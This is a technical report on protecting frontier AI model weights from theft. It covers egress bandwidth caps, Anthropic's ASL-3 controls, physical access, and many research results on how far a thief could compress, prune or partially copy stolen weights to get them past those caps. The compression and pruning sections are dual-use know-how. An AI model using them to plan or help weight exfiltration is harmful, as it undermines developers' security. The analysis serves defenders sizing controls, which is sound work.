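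Thiergart and colleagues state that the control depends on the protected models being much larger than the outputs that need to leave. If they are not, an organisation needs other controls. This condition may be hard to meet in the draft's main case, a company whose models do most of its AI research. A line of 16 kilobits per second carries about 500 tokens of uncompressed text per second. Ten copies of a model that each write 50 tokens per second would fill it, and such a company might want to run thousands of copies.

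The draft therefore suggests several ways to save bandwidth. Systems that need a lot of data from the model can move into the enclave, as interpretability research does. The enclave can send only the model's final answer, without the intermediate reasoning, or combine many results into a summary. The strongest model can also send out a high-level plan for an experiment, which less capable models in the larger network then carry out. This saves the most data when the plan is short and the code and logs are long, but the quality of the experiment is limited by how well the weaker models carry it out.

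A company may have several enclaves, each within a single facility, but it may not connect them directly by network. If ten enclaves hold the same weights and each has its own line of 16 kilobits per second, a thief who controls all ten could take out 125 GB in about ten weeks. The two-year guarantee requires the combined rate of all the lines to stay below 16 kilobits per second.

Anything too large for the line has to travel on encrypted disks with physical safeguards. This is a serious problem for companies that train one model at several sites, because the sites have to keep exchanging gradients. A full set of gradients for a trillion-parameter model, at 16 bits per value, is 2 TB and would need about 32 years to cross the line. A courier could deliver it on a disk in a day, but large training runs normally exchange gradients many times an hour.

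Thiergart and colleagues accept that such training may be infeasible under their rules. They speculate that a form of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) could work around this, with the sites exchanging gradients on disks once a day. They also leave open whether anyone can secure a long-distance network connection against a state. If not, disks would be the only option for high-volume transfers.

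### Anthropic's egress controls

Anthropic began using egress controls in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new security controls. Most followed established practice, such as requiring employees who want access to the weights to give a reason and get a second person's approval. Anthropic considered the egress controls more unusual and experimental.

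The controls restrict how fast data can leave the environments that hold the weights, and security systems can block traffic when unusual volumes suggest a theft. Anthropic called the controls preliminary. It expected the limits to become low enough over time to make it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed, even for an attacker who had seriously compromised its other systems. This goal relies on detection, so it is a weaker aim than a lifetime budget.

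To restrict outgoing traffic, Anthropic first had to find out what was leaving its systems and why. It found that this knowledge improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks, even before the limits were tight. Any company could plausibly benefit in the same way, since staff can spot an unusual transfer more easily when they know what the usual ones are. Anthropic also described the controls as preparation because it might one day have to keep weights on *air-gapped* networks, which have no connection to outside networks.

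In February 2026 Anthropic still listed egress limits first among ten notable controls in a report on the risks of its models. It described them as network-level restrictions that make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. The wording suggests that the limits give defenders time to detect a theft, rather than setting a hard physical cap as the SL5 draft does. According to ai.rud.is, the August edition also listed egress limits among its ten controls. Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which, so outsiders cannot tell how tight or complete the limits are.

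Both editions also exclude the attackers that the SL5 draft is meant to defend against. Anthropic aims to protect ASL-3 models against criminals, activists and most corporate spies, but not against states that use previously unknown vulnerabilities or against insiders with access to systems that process the weights. In the August report, Anthropic said that no frontier model developer was yet secure against such attackers.

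Anthropic's views on air gaps have shifted during 2026. In May the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, the time in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security and run real workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity. It said it had put less effort into the matching physical controls, but planned to run models for inference (answering requests) in isolated environments in the near future. It has not published the productivity figures, which would help to show whether other companies could adopt the same approach.

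### Disks and people with access to the machines

A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold 1 TB, or eight copies of the 125 GB payload. A bandwidth limit on a cable can't stop someone from carrying the card out of the building. Thiergart and colleagues therefore combine the limit with rules for the rooms where staff can reach protected data. People enter through a double-door lobby that stops anyone from slipping in behind them, and they work in pairs. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones have to stay outside.

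Disks also leave for legitimate reasons, such as when they are moved to another enclave or when broken equipment is thrown out. A full copy of the weights is larger than any sensible egress cap, so the security of a disk that holds one depends entirely on encrypting it and keeping the key away from potential thieves. The developer needs to log each disk's serial number and who handled it, and destroy old disks on site.

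Physical access is harder to control when another company owns the building. Anthropic's models run in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three also develop their own AI models, and their staff can reach the machines. Someone who reads the weights directly from a machine's memory doesn't have to send them over the limited line.

In late 2025 this led to a public dispute, in which a critic argued that Anthropic was breaking its own policy. Anthropic had promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams, but the critic thought a team from one of the cloud companies, with a senior executive's support, could probably extract the weights. The critic thought an attempt was unlikely, and put the chance that any of the three companies would consider it worth the risk within a year at about 6 per cent.

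Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer replied that the ASL-3 protections applied in cloud environments without exception, but would not discuss particular partners. Another Anthropic representative said that the policy did not cover threats from sophisticated insiders, who could include a partner's staff with authorised access to the weights. This person's impression was that Anthropic was well protected against people who could reach the machines but were not authorised to access the weights.

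The policy's wording made the disagreement worse. Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has, or can request, access to "systems that process model weights". Read literally, this could cover many data-centre workers who are not permitted to see the weights themselves. The representative had understood the term more narrowly and was unsure why the policy was worded that way.

The technical question is whether a person with unlimited access to a machine can read its memory. One defender of the cloud companies said that Amazon's servers give its staff no way to read customers' data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in the design. A critic answered that such designs have a long history of failing against attackers who can open up the hardware. Thiergart and colleagues lend the critic some support by observing that the commercial threat models for current AI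 chips leave out physical attacks.

Anthropic requires its cloud partners to match its own controls, including audit logs, protection against insiders and approval for access. In October 2026, as it began building more of its own data centres, it added their physical security to its goals, with a target date of July 2027.

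## Storing each weight in fewer bits

The 125 GB payload in the two-year example is based on the assumption that a thief would need at least one bit per weight. Models usually use 16 bits per weight when training ends, but a company has already published a 27-billion-parameter model that uses 1.125 and keeps about nine-tenths of its original test score. The main technique for making files this small is *quantization*, which rounds each weight to one of a few permitted values.

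### Rounding to 16 levels

Suppose a group contains four weights: −0.62, −0.17, 0.04 and 0.88. Four bits can distinguish 16 levels, which leaves 15 equal steps between the smallest weight and the largest. The size of one step is the *scale factor*:

(0.88 + 0.62) ÷ 15 = 0.1

To store a weight, the computer divides it by 0.1, rounds the result to a whole number and adds 6, which gives a code from 0 to 15. To restore the weight, it subtracts 6 and multiplies by 0.1. With 2 bits there are only four levels, 0.5 apart.

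| Original weight | 4-bit code | Restored from 4 bits | Restored from 2 bits |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −0.62 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| −0.17 | 4 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.88 | 15 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

At 4 bits, the largest error is 0.04. At 2 bits it is 0.17, and the sum of the squared errors is 18 times as large. As a rule, removing one bit roughly doubles the step and quadruples the squared error.

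The file also has to include the scale factors. If 128 weights share one 16-bit scale factor, that adds 0.125 bits per weight, so a "2-bit" file uses at least 2.125.

Simple rounding treats every error as equally harmful. GPTQ (2023) instead runs sample text through the model and tries to round the weights so that each layer's outputs change as little as possible. After rounding one weight, it cancels part of the error by adjusting the weights not yet rounded. Methods like this made 4-bit models practical but fail badly at 2 bits.

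### Codebooks for groups of weights

*Vector quantization* rounds several weights together. The file includes a *codebook*, a numbered list of typical groups of weights, and stores each actual group as the number of the closest entry. A codebook with 65,536 entries needs 16 bits per number, so if each entry describes eight weights, the numbers take up 2 bits per weight. The codebook adds about 1 MB, which is negligible if enough weights share it.

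Rounding each weight separately restricts groups of weights to points on a regular grid, including combinations that hardly ever occur. A codebook can put its entries where real groups of weights are common, so the errors are smaller for the same number of bits.

Information theory limits how much this can help. If the weights are independent and follow a bell curve with variance σ², the average squared error at R bits per weight cannot be smaller than

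σ² × 2^(−2R)

At 2 bits per weight, the minimum possible error is 6.25 per cent of the variance. The best possible method that rounds each weight separately has an error of 11.75 per cent. *Beyond 4 bits* (Sukthanker, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) reports errors on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B of 11.8 per cent with separate rounding and 8.0 per cent with a codebook for groups of eight weights. The codebook removed about two-thirds of the excess over the minimum. Better codebooks can reduce the error only a little further, and most recent progress comes from retraining the model to compensate for the remaining error.

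### Lossless coding of 16-bit weights

A thief who wants an exact copy can shrink 16-bit weights by only about a third. The usual format, bfloat16, uses one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the rough size of the number, and seven for its digits. The sign and digits look almost random, so the savings come mainly from the exponents, which vary less because most weights are of similar size. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) reports that models use only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents, and some of these far more often than others.

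A lossless coder gives short codes to common exponents and long codes to rare ones, much as Morse code does with letters. *ZipServ* (2026) reports that the exponent carries 2.57 to 2.74 bits of information in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, so a weight can be reduced from 16 bits to about 10.6. A trillion-parameter model would shrink from 2 TB to 1.3 TB. Further lossless savings would be small, since random numbers drawn from a bell curve carry 10.46 bits each in the same format, according to *LCT* (2026).

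These savings also don't add to those from quantization. As *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) points out, a weight in a fixed low-bit format no longer has an eight-bit exponent to compress.

### Results from 4 bits down to 1

The losses at 4 bits are small. Sukthanker and colleagues tested models with 3.8, 8 and 30 billion parameters on seven question-answering tests, and the best 4-bit versions lost between 1.3 and 2.3 points. On tests that required writing out mathematical solutions or code, the two smaller models lost more, 7.4 and 4.9 points, while the 30-billion-parameter model lost nothing.

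Below 4 bits per weight, results depend heavily on the method. *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf*, released in July 2026 by the start-up PrismML, compares several versions of two open models on the same 15 tests. The last column of the table shows how large a trillion-parameter model would be at the same number of bits per weight.

| Version | Bits per weight | Average score | Score at 16 bits | Size at a trillion parameters |
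|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.6-27B, sold as "4-bit" | 5.2 | 85.0 | 85.1 | 650 GB |
| Gemma-4-31B, sold as "2-bit" | 3.0 | 73.3 | 84.6 | 375 GB |
| Qwen3.6-27B, sold as "2-bit" | 2.8 | 72.7 | 85.1 | 350 GB |
| PrismML's three-value version of Qwen3.6-27B | 1.71 | 80.5 | 85.1 | 214 GB |
| PrismML's two-value version of Qwen3.6-27B | 1.125 | 76.1 | 85.1 | 141 GB |

Both of PrismML's versions did better than the conventional versions at about 3 bits, despite using only about 40 to 60 per cent as many bits per weight. In the three-value version, each weight is −1, 0 or +1 times a scale factor that 128 weights share. The two-value version works the same way but without the zero.

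Storing weights in fewer bits can lower scores much more on some tasks than on others, and an average doesn't show this. The 2.8-bit version scored 88.9 on MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, against 93.4 for the original. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, its score fell from 87.8 to 56.4. Sukthanker and colleagues found the same pattern at 2 bits. With a good codebook, their 3.8-billion-parameter model kept 89 per cent of its question-answering score but at best half of its score on written maths and code. When they rounded each weight separately, without retraining, all three models scored zero on the written tasks.

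Lei, Huang and colleagues (2026) report the best result near 2 bits in *E8-QAT*. They worked with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. Their codebook is a lattice, a regular arrangement of points in eight dimensions, so the computer can calculate the nearest entry instead of searching a list. They compressed the model, then retrained it while repeatedly rounding the weights to the lattice, so it learned to work with the rounded values.

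The compressed model scored 55.7 on LiveCodeBench before retraining. Retraining it with six passes over about 51 million tokens raised this to 80.1, close to the original's 81.4. The retrained model matched the original's average on four reasoning tests and scored 83.0 on following instructions, compared with the original's 85.4. The same method did less well on Llama-3.1-8B, whose average on the four tests fell from 72.5 to 65.1.

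Lei and colleagues left 7.9 per cent of the weights at 16 bits, so their "2-bit" model averages about 3.1 bits per weight. If a thief stored that 7.9 per cent at 4 bits instead, the average would fall to about 2.2. That would probably make the model only slightly worse, given how well 4-bit models perform, but Lei and colleagues did not test it.

PrismML's versions apply the low-bit format to the whole language model, so they are a better guide to the size of a stolen file. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* reports that the 1.125-bit version's mathematics score fell only from 95.3 to 91.7, but its score for using software tools fell from 80.0 to 66.0. A thief would therefore lose a good deal more by using this version as an autonomous agent than as an assistant for calculations.

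The technique is still improving. In September 2026, PrismML's *Introducing Bonsai 2 27B* reported that a three-value version of the newer Qwen3.8 27B kept 98.2 per cent of the original's performance at 1.76 bits per weight. Cornelißen (2026), in *Bonsai 2 27B* on the German trade site KIberblick, wrote that the first tests dampened this promise. Two months later, PrismML's *Introducing Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B* announced substantially better agentic coding in a file of the same size, 5.9 GB.

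All of these models are far smaller than the trillion-parameter example. Larger models may tolerate compression better. In tests by Sukthanker and colleagues, the 30-billion-parameter model kept all its skill at written tasks at 2 bits per weight, while the smaller ones lost much of theirs. But the models also differed in design, so size may not be the reason.

### Why a thief can compress harder

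A company that serves users needs weights that its chips can multiply at full speed for every token. This favours 4-bit formats, which Nvidia's Blackwell chips support directly (Jin, IslamBouli and colleagues, *BiLoCo*, 2026). A thief, by contrast, has to unpack the file only once and can take days to do so.

PrismML's three-value model takes up 7.2 GB in use, because its software stores each weight in 2 bits, a size chips handle easily. A choice among three values carries only 1.585 bits of information. Five weights have 243 possible combinations and a byte has 256 possible values, so five weights fit into one byte, at 1.6 bits each. A thief could pack the weights this way before transfer and unpack them afterward, reducing the file to be moved to about 5.9 GB.

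A thief can also compress the weights first, then repair the damage by retraining them on other computers after the theft. Lei and colleagues started their retraining from compressed weights in this way. Sukthanker and colleagues estimate that conventional training of this kind takes about 14 bytes of memory per parameter, which is 14 TB for a trillion parameters, or all the memory of 175 processors with 80 GB each. An intruder would struggle to hide such a job on the developer's machines. Compression without retraining takes less memory because it can proceed one layer at a time.

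A thief who already has the file can also repair the model without keeping it small. A company that retrains a 2-bit model has to keep every weight on one of the permitted values, but the thief can convert the weights back to 16-bit numbers and train them without that restriction.

### Compressing first and retraining later

Brown and colleagues, whose theft scenario assumed weights compressed to half a bit per parameter, tested how well such compression works. They divided each layer's weights into groups and built a codebook by clustering similar groups. They then subtracted the decompressed weights from the originals and compressed the difference in the same way, for up to four rounds. To restore the model, they decompressed the weights and trained it on general text, then on examples of instructions and answers.

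Their main measure was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, on which guessing scores about 25.

| Model | Tokens of retraining | Bits per parameter | Score of the copy | Score of the original |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1 billion | 2.03 | 55.5 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1 billion | 1.15 | 54.9 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1 billion | 0.58 | 48.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 50 million | 3.01 | 65.5 | 70.5 |
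| Qwen2-7B | 50 million | 2.26 | 61.2 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 50 million | 1.5 | 48.5 | 70.5 |

The paper labels these rows backwards, so "low compression" means the smallest file. It also describes 1.15 bits as 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is about 14.

Brown and colleagues gave the same billion tokens of training to models with random weights, to test whether retraining alone could have taught the small model its answers. The smaller one scored 25.6 and the larger 27.4, close to guessing, so the knowledge must have come from the compressed files.

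The retraining used a billion tokens, about one part in 7,000 of the 7 trillion on which Qwen2-1.5B was originally trained. If the same proportion were enough for a model that cost $200 million to train, restoring it would cost less than $30,000. Nobody has shown that this proportion is enough for a frontier model, but the cost could be many times higher and still not deter a serious thief.

Qwen2-7B, the larger model, did much worse at 1.5 bits than the smaller one did at 1.15. But it received only a twentieth as much retraining, so the result does not show that larger models are harder to compress. The thief's method also lost its advantage over ordinary methods at higher precision. AQLM, an established codebook method, scored 65.6 on Qwen2-7B at about 3 bits, practically the same as the thief's method.

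The 1.15-bit copy's MMLU score probably overstates its quality. On ordinary web text, the original Qwen2-1.5B's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among 27 equally likely tokens, compared with 40 for the copy. Brown and colleagues did not report tests of programming or long mathematical solutions, where other compressed models lose the most performance.

Brown and colleagues' most extreme figure is 0.1 bits per parameter, to which they suggest Llama-3-70B might compress. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model would fit into 12.5 GB. The evidence for this figure is much weaker because they based it only on the error in the weights and did not test whether the compressed model could still perform any task.

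The small error is hard to interpret. If the weights were independent and normally distributed, the formula above would give a squared error of at least 87 per cent of the variance at 0.1 bits per weight, which is nearly as bad as replacing every weight with zero. The reported error may be small because the model has structure that simpler statistics miss. But Brown and colleagues defined the error as the average squared difference, not as a share of the variance, so a model with small weights would have a small error even if the copy were useless.

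### Is there a minimum size?

Estimates of how much information a parameter can store seem to imply a minimum size for a stolen copy. Allen-Zhu (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on artificial collections of facts, each linking a name, a property and a value. The models stored at most about 2 bits of such knowledge per parameter, and quantization to 8 bits did not lower this limit. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models of different sizes on random data, which a model can only memorize because it has no patterns to learn. All the models reached their limit at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

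If a model were full of random data at 3.6 bits per parameter, a copy at 1.71 bits would lose more than half of it. PrismML's results are consistent with this. Allen-Zhu and Morris measured the most that a model can store when researchers keep adding facts or noise, whereas a compressed model only has to remain useful, which it can do after losing many details. Much of what it loses, such as facts from encyclopedias, is public, so a thief can train the model on it again.

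PrismML's scores partly fit this explanation. At 1.71 bits, the knowledge score fell by about 6 points and the mathematics score by only 2. But the instruction-following score fell by nearly 7, so compression damages other abilities as well as factual recall.

*On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds for a different minimum of 1.58 bits per weight, the information in a choice among three values. The argument concerns the range of functions that quantized models can approximate in principle, but a thief needs only an imperfect copy of one model. PrismML's two-value version keeps 89.5 per cent of the original score at 1.125 bits per weight.

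No known minimum therefore makes it safe for a developer to assume that a stolen copy needs at least one bit per parameter. A capable copy of a 27-billion-parameter model already exists at only slightly more than that, and the 0.58-bit copy of Qwen2-1.5B still scored far better than chance. At 0.58 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model would take up about 73 GB, which could be sent in 14 months over a connection slow enough that a one-bit copy would take two years. The tenfold safety margin, which corresponds to 0.1 bits per parameter, is easier to defend. A thief may also be able to leave out some of the weights.

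### Models that are already small

High compression ratios partly reflect a 16-bit starting point. Many models no longer run at that precision, and *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) names Kimi-K2 as a frontier model that uses weight quantization. A thief who compresses a trillion-parameter model to one bit per parameter shrinks a 16-bit file by a factor of 16 but a 4-bit file by only a factor of 4, and the payload is 125 GB in both cases. A developer should therefore estimate the payload in gigabytes rather than divide the size of its own file by a published ratio.

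Developers may use more parameters as they store each one in fewer bits. *1-Bit Wonder* finds that, for a fixed amount of weight memory, models generally work better with more parameters at fewer bits each. If developers make this change, their files will leave less room for further compression, so the payload will be closer in size to the working model.

### Training weights to resist compression

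Developers could also try to make their weights harder to compress. When the rows of a weight matrix are correlated, they repeat some of the same information, so a codebook can compress them more. Brown and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 100 million tokens with a penalty that sums the squared covariances between different rows of each weight matrix. This pushes the rows to vary independently while the model keeps its ability to predict text.

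This made the model 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress. The effect was noisy, but it was most consistent at few bits per parameter, where it would matter most to a thief. Brown and colleagues again measured the error in the weights, so a thief might cancel some of the benefit by retraining the model.

A 10 per cent larger payload would extend the two-year theft by about ten weeks. A developer could get the same delay by slowing the outgoing line by about a tenth, without retraining the model.

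## Sending fewer weights: pruning, low-rank factors and partial copies

A thief who has already reduced each weight to a few bits can shrink the file further by leaving some weights out. *Pruning* deletes the weights that contribute least to a model's output. Researchers have removed nearly half the weights of a trillion-parameter model this way with little loss of coding ability but greater losses on other tasks.

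### The cost of recording positions

Suppose a thief deletes half the weights in a file, choosing them one by one. The receiver then needs to know where the remaining weights belong. One simple way to record this is a map with one bit for each original position, 1 if the weight was kept and 0 if it was deleted. For a trillion-parameter model, the map alone takes up 125 GB.

If a share p of the weights survives, at b bits each, and their positions follow no pattern, the file needs at least this many bits per original weight:

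p × b + H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H(p) is the smallest possible size, in bits per original weight, of a map showing which weights survive. It is 1 when half the weights survive and 0.47 when a tenth survive.

| Share of weights kept | At 16 bits each | At 4 bits each | At 1 bit each |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| Half | 9 | 3 | 1.5 |
| A tenth | 2.07 | 0.87 | 0.57 |

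Deleting half the weights saves a lot of space when each weight takes 16 bits, but at 1 bit per weight it makes the file larger, because the file must also include a map of which weights were deleted. PrismML's three-value format combines pruning with storing weights in fewer bits, since a weight of zero is a deleted weight. If a third of the weights are zero, the map takes 0.918 bits per weight and the signs of the remaining weights add 0.667. The total is 1.585 bits per weight, the same as storing a choice among three equally likely values.

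### Removing whole experts

The map adds almost no data if a thief deletes weights in large blocks. Many recent models have suitable blocks because they use a *mixture of experts*. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Kimi-K2, an open model with just over a trillion parameters, has 384 experts in a layer and uses eight at a time. Recording which experts remain takes 384 bits per layer.

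Experts hold most of the weights in mixture-of-experts models, for example 116 billion of the 122 billion in Qwen3.5-122B. The shared parts have to stay, so deleting half the experts removes slightly less than half the file. *ConMoE* (2026) measured reductions of 46 to 47 per cent in three models with 7 to 31 billion parameters.

In *REAP the Experts*, Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) pruned a version of Kimi-K2 that already stored its weights in 4 bits. They ran sample text through the model and scored each expert by the average size of its contribution when the router chose it. They then deleted the lowest-scoring experts in every layer, without retraining.

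| Test | All experts | Three-quarters | Half |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Writing code | 63.1 | 64.0 | 62.4 |
| Fixing faults in real software | 55.4 | 58.0 | 57.6 |
| Using software tools | 66.6 | 63.5 | 56.4 |
| Using tools over several turns | 35.5 | 26.3 | 16.4 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 78.0 | 77.3 | 64.3 |

The small gains are probably noise, since Lasby and colleagues pruned the largest models only once. The losses in tool use are much larger. The choice of which experts to delete also matters a great deal. When they deleted the half of the experts that the router used least, the coding score fell to 5.6 and the model fixed none of the software faults.

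Smaller models seem to tolerate less pruning. Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models*, improved the choice of which experts to delete by also measuring which pairs contribute to the same tokens. With code as the sample text, deleting 40 per cent of Qwen3.5-35B's experts lowered its score on the programming test LiveCodeBench from 64.3 to 62.4, and deleting 50 per cent lowered it to 48.0. School mathematics scores stayed above 90 throughout, but the MMLU exam score fell from 65 to 30, not far above guessing.

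The MMLU result may be unreliable. One of the larger models in the same tests scored only 27 before any pruning, so the test set-up probably failed to elicit what the models knew.

### Combining pruning with quantization

The size savings from pruning and quantization multiply. If pruning leaves 53 per cent of a trillion weights and each takes 4 bits, the file shrinks from 2 TB to 265 GB. The pruned Kimi-K2 shows that this combination can work at full scale, at least for coding.

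Chen, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Compression for Large-Scale MoE Deployment on Edge*, went further and tried to run DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, on a laptop with 128 GB of memory. Rounding every weight to an average of 1.56 bits made the model produce garbled text, and they judged that pruning alone would have to delete over 90 per cent of the weights. They instead deleted a quarter of the experts, leaving 508 billion parameters, and stored the most sensitive remaining weights more precisely than the others.

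The compressed model takes 103 GB, or about 1.2 bits per original weight, and produces more than five tokens per second on the laptop. Chen and colleagues report that it did better than a 140 GB version that kept all the experts and used uniform rounding. They do not compare it with the 16-bit original, so the total loss in quality is unclear. At the same ratio, a trillion-parameter model would take about 154 GB.

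### Low-rank factors

Another way to send fewer numbers is to replace a large matrix with the product of two thin ones. A matrix with d rows and d columns contains d² numbers. The product of a d × r matrix and an r × d matrix is the same size, but the two *low-rank factors* contain only 2dr numbers. This saves space whenever r is less than half of d.

With d = 8,192 and r = 512, for example, the count falls from 67.1 million numbers to 8.4 million, an eighth as many. At 16 bits per number, the factors use 2 bits per original weight.

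The product of the factors can represent only matrices with a simple structure. In a large matrix of independent random numbers, even the best factors of this size miss about 79 per cent of the variance. Rounding each number to 2 bits takes the same space and can miss as little as 11.75 per cent. Trained matrices contain patterns, so low-rank factors do better on them than on random numbers, but the patterns must be strong for the factors to match rounding. Lasby and colleagues describe low-rank methods as independent of expert pruning, and a thief could also quantize the factors, so these savings multiply too, although the errors would also accumulate.

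Low-rank factors work much better for *changes* to a model. In LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, the original weights stay fixed and training produces only a pair of thin factors for each matrix. At r = 16, the factors contain 1/256 as many numbers as the 8,192 × 8,192 matrix. If a trillion-parameter model consisted entirely of such matrices, its LoRA factors would take 7.8 GB at 16 bits per number.

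### Models tuned from a public base

If a company fine-tunes a public model, a thief needs to steal only the difference between the public weights and the fine-tuned ones. LoRA makes this difference small by design. Ordinary fine-tuning may change any weight, but *ZipLLM* (2025) reports that most weights remain nearly unchanged.

*Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates* (2025) stores only whether each weight went up or down, together with scale factors for the rows or columns. This takes about one bit per weight, the same as the earlier methods that *Seeing Delta Parameters as JPEG Images* (2025) describes. For a trillion parameters that is 125 GB, as large as a one-bit copy of the whole model. But the thief would get a much better model, because the errors affect only the small changes to the weights. *Breaking the Compression Ceiling* (2025) also prunes the quantized difference,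 which shrinks it further.

Some exact differences between model versions can be stored in far less than one bit per weight. In reinforcement learning, companies often train a model on one group of machines and repeatedly send the updated weights to another group that runs it. In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared successive versions of a 30-billion-parameter model under five kinds of training. Only 0.6 to 0.7 per cent of the 16-bit weights changed in each update. Almost all the weights in the trainer's more precise 32-bit copy changed, but most changes were too small to survive rounding to 16 bits.

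For a model with 671 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues put one update at about 31 GB, compared with 1,342 GB for a full copy. Each changed weight takes up 6 bytes in the update, 4 for its position and 2 for its new value. Recording the gaps between positions and compressing the values losslessly cuts this to about 3.2 bytes, which would reduce the update to about 17 GB.

A complete fine-tune consists of hundreds of such updates, so its total difference is larger. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) found that over 98 per cent of weights were still identical after eight training steps. Hu and colleagues also found that updates tend to change the same weights. By the tenth update, about three-quarters of the weights that changed had changed before. The total difference therefore grows more slowly than the number of updates,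 but neither paper gives its size for a whole training run.

These figures also matter to a developer if an earlier version of its private model has been stolen. A thief who already had the previous version could receive a 17 GB update in about 100 days over the 16-kilobit-per-second line from the two-year example.

### Why a public model does not help against private training

A developer that trains from scratch starts with random numbers, so a weight in its model has no particular relation to the weight in the same position in a public model. If the two sets of weights are unrelated and equally spread out, their difference has twice the variance of either set. Sending the difference then takes half a bit more per weight than sending the private weights directly at the same accuracy, according to the formula for the minimum rounding error.

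In a related comparison within one model, Lasby and colleagues found that experts in the same layer were much further apart than an expert was from its own fine-tuned version. Reordering the parts of each expert to match the others as closely as possible did not bring them close together. The experts had at least trained together, so two models from different companies are unlikely to match any better.

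### The value of a partial copy

A token passes through a model's layers in order. A thief who has only the first half of the layers gets activations that are useless without the second half, and would have to train a replacement for it. Brown and colleagues therefore assume in their theft scenario that part of a model is worth far less than the whole.

They studied a defence in which the developer regularly transforms the weights without changing the model's behaviour, so that pieces taken at different times no longer fit together. They found that an attacker could undo much of the transformation. When they placed one recovered layer from a 1.5-billion-parameter model into a related 0.5-billion-parameter model, the layer became useful after only tens of training steps, and the MMLU score recovered. But recovering useful weights for all the layers at once was much harder.

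The single-layer result suggests that a thief with most of a model could repair small gaps with little effort. It doesn't show that one stolen layer is valuable, because the rest of the model was already working. Brown and colleagues did not continue the recovery to a complete model, so the difficulty of relearning everything at once is only weak evidence that partial theft would fail.

They also hid a 128-bit mark in the weights of one layer to record when and where that copy was in use. The mark survived fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens, though they did not test deliberate attempts to remove it. If every layer had its own mark, even a partial copy could help investigators trace a theft.

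A subset of a model's experts is more useful than a subset of its layers, because the router can send each token to the experts that remain. The subset can also preserve one skill while losing others. Lasby and colleagues found that pruned models wrote code well when the experts were chosen using samples of code. When general web text was used instead, coding ability collapsed, and several models scored zero. They cite earlier researchers who deleted up to 80 per cent of a model's experts without retraining, and others who kept a single expert after fine-tuning for one task.

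Nobody has shown that a frontier model can lose 80 per cent of its experts and remain excellent at a difficult skill. If a trillion-parameter model could, and experts made up 95 per cent of its weights, it would shrink to 240 billion parameters, or 120 GB at 4 bits. That is slightly smaller than a one-bit copy of the whole model and avoids the damage of one-bit rounding. A thief may not care whether the copy can still answer general-knowledge questions, so a developer worried about a particular dangerous ability should estimate the payload needed to steal that ability.

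### Training a smaller model inside the enclave

*Distillation*, which here means using the developer's own processors to train a smaller model that imitates the original, could produce a far smaller payload than compression. An imitation with 10 billion parameters would take up only 5 GB at 4 bits per weight.

In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt doubted this approach for reasons besides the difficulty of hiding it. An intruder would have to run the training on someone else's machines, and only some of those machines might be set up for it. The intruder could instead steal the training code, which is small, and use it elsewhere. Training inside the data centre would then save the intruder only the cost of the processors and whatever training the large model's help made unnecessary. Greenblatt concluded that this was not clearly easier than training one's own model, unless processors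 were extremely scarce.

A rough calculation indicates how visible the run would be. Suppose the imitation trains on a trillion tokens and the large model uses 32 billion parameters per token. Training the imitation takes about 6 × 10^22 arithmetic operations, and running the large model takes about the same number. A processor that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second would need almost ten years for both, so 1,000 processors would need about three and a half days.

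An unexplained job of that size should stand out in a small research enclave, but it might not in a company with hundreds of thousands of processors, where AI agents start many of the jobs. Greenblatt's answer therefore depends on the developer knowing what every large job is for. An egress cap cannot replace that knowledge, because it would let a 5 GB file out in about a month.

### Payload estimates for a trillion parameters

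The table below applies when the developer trained the model privately and the thief has no earlier version of it. "At scale" means that researchers have run a model with hundreds of billions of parameters or more at about the same number of bits per original weight, though sometimes with serious losses. The one-bit row is based on PrismML's 27-billion-parameter model at 1.125 bits and on the even smaller models that Brown and colleagues tested.

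The last row assumes that removing half of all the weights would not ruin a model that already has only one bit per weight, and that the removed blocks are large enough to need no map of their positions. Removing half the experts but keeping the shared parts would give a file nearer 66 GB. The times are for the 16-kilobit line.

| What the thief sends | Size | Time to leave | Evidence |
|---|---:|---:|---|
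| All weights at 16 bits | 2 TB | 32 years | Demonstrated at scale |
| All weights at 4 bits | 500 GB | 8 years | Demonstrated at scale |
| Half the experts removed, the rest at 4 bits | 265 GB | 4 years | Demonstrated at scale, with large losses outside coding |
| A quarter of the experts removed, the rest at about 1.6 bits | 154 GB | 2.5 years | Demonstrated at scale, total loss unclear |
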